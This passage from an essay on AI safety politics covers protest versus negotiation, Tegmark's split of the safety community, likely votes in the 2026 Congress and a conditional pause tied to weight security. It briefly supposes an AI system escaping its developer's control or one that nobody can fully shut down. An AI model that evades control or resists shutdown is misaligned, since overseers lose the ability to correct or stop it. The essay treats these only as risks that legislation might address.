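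The reply is that outside pressure and inside negotiation depend on each other. Pressure makes a company want to offer something, and people who know its systems can ask for isolation instead of a report. Outside campaigners can then tell the public whether the company delivered it. Public concern about the Hugging Face attack may have helped persuade the companies to promise to admit embedded evaluators, but people with technical knowledge still have to negotiate full access.

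This division of labour stops working if the two groups attack each other. In an online discussion of PauseAI's methods, one participant feared that an AI company could pay for articles comparing the group to environmental vandals. Protests convey little information, so a passer-by could not easily tell that experts agreed with the protesters. If negotiators then disowned PauseAI to protect themselves, they might benefit from the contrast, but they would also weaken the pressure on companies to negotiate.

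Tegmark wants the disagreement to be public. In *Which side of the AI safety community are you in?*, he divides people worried about AI into those who would race to build superintelligence safely and those who would not race at all. People in both groups had signed a 2023 statement on the risk of extinction, which let company heads express alarm without agreeing to stop. He wrote the 2025 statement on superintelligence partly to separate the two groups. He believes that most decision-makers are aware only of the choice between supporting AI and opposing it.

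He argues for agreeing on a prohibition before its details by pointing to how other laws were made. Legislators first agreed that they wanted to ban child pornography, for example, and experts then worked out how to define a child and what counted as pornography. If campaigners had needed precise definitions first, opponents could have argued about wording indefinitely. The comparison is weaker for AI because nobody has seen a superintelligence, whereas people could recognise clear cases of child pornography before anyone defined it.

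Tegmark also invites company employees who are afraid to sign to tell him privately that they will do so if, say, five or ten of their colleagues do. If ten people at a company would each sign only alongside nine others, all ten can sign together once he knows about them. An OpenAI employee replied that nobody there would suffer for signing. Another commenter thought people were hesitating because of how the company might treat them in future.

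Several commenters disliked the division into two camps. One worried that it would harden groups whose members could otherwise hold more varied views. Another answered that the alliance was worth breaking up, since some people in it were working to build what the others wanted to prevent. A third suggested that the real disagreement is over whether alignment research is worth doing even though it might provide "cover for racing". This is the same worry about substitution, applied to research instead of reporting rules.

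The division also does not quite match the choice between a pause and narrower measures. According to Tegmark, people who oppose racing tend to support binding safety standards, while those who would race safely prefer voluntary commitments. That would put a compulsory testing law on the same side as a prohibition. Amodei fits neither camp well, because he wants binding tests but not a general pause. Advocates of a halt who treat him as an opponent on everything would lose an ally for the law that would let them find out who is training what.

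### What the new Congress could pass

Democrats won the November 2026 midterm elections by a wide margin. Wiblin, who wants the government to slow AI development, gives them at least 250 of the 435 seats in the House and 56 of the 100 in the Senate. He thinks AI was perhaps the fourth or fifth most important reason for voters' anger. Most Senate bills need 60 votes to overcome a filibuster, which blocks a vote by prolonging debate. President Trump can then veto a bill, and overriding him takes two-thirds of each chamber.

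| Step | Votes needed | Republican votes needed if every Democrat agrees |
|---|---|---|
| Pass the House | 218 | 0 |
| End a filibuster in the Senate | 60 | 4 |
| Override a veto in the Senate | 67 | 11 |
| Override a veto in the House | 290 | Up to 40 |

Winning over four Republican senators seems achievable. Josh Hawley, John Kennedy and Marsha Blackburn have already pushed for action on AI, and Wiblin guesses that many of their colleagues quietly agree. Eleven would be a quarter of all Republican senators, and one more would be needed for each Democrat who refused.

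Some proposals might still get enough votes. Wiblin thinks 70, 80 or even 90 senators could support measures that both parties already like. Besides whistleblower protection and incident reporting, he mentions "kill switches", and he is more confident about stronger controls on chip exports to China and tougher action against smuggling. Wiblin is an advocate, and he made these estimates before the new members had voted on anything.

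One popular idea is a conditional pause, in which Congress could forbid companies to train more powerful models until they had secured their existing ones. Members of both parties worry that China may be stealing model weights, so legislators who would reject a bill to pause AI might vote for this one because its purpose is to stop Chinese theft. The bill would not address the risk of a model escaping its developer's control, and a company with good security could continue training at once.

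Voters may also respond better to familiar reasons. Engagious' *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026) describes focus groups in July and August whose members recorded their reactions to messages about AI. One story in favour of safety guardrails appealed to both conservative and liberal men and women. It began with present harms such as lost jobs and damage to children, then covered the attack on Hugging Face, and ended with future catastrophe. Focus groups are small, and people who like a message in a test may not base their vote on it.

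Congress can do some things with little risk of a veto. It could fund CAISSI, which Wiblin expects to become the main federal AI regulator, through the annual defence bill, which a president is reluctant to block. Senators can question and reject nominees for AI posts. Committees can ask company staff under oath which models their companies are training, how much compute they are using, and whether they have withheld embarrassing safety tests. The answers would amount to a single round of compute reporting without a new law.

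The veto makes substitution more likely because it blocks bills that lack two-thirds support, probably including any direct limit on training. Members could then pass only the narrower measures and tell voters that they had acted. The carbon tax experiments suggest that it would be better to consider the stronger policy first, since doing so did not reduce support for the weaker one, even among policy school graduates. If legislators react the same way, Congress could vote first on a bill to slow training and lose it to the veto without hurting the reporting law's chances.

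Wiblin doubts that today's level of concern can produce a two-thirds majority for a real slowdown. He expects that would take another event at least as shocking as the Hugging Face attack, such as an AI system that disables critical infrastructure or that nobody can fully shut down. He predicts that legislators who know little about AI would then want a message they could explain to voters, and that they would settle on "ban superintelligence". Tegmark plans to settle the wording once the political will exists, which assumes that experts would have time. After a disaster they might have only days or weeks, so Wiblin wants people to draft the legislation now.
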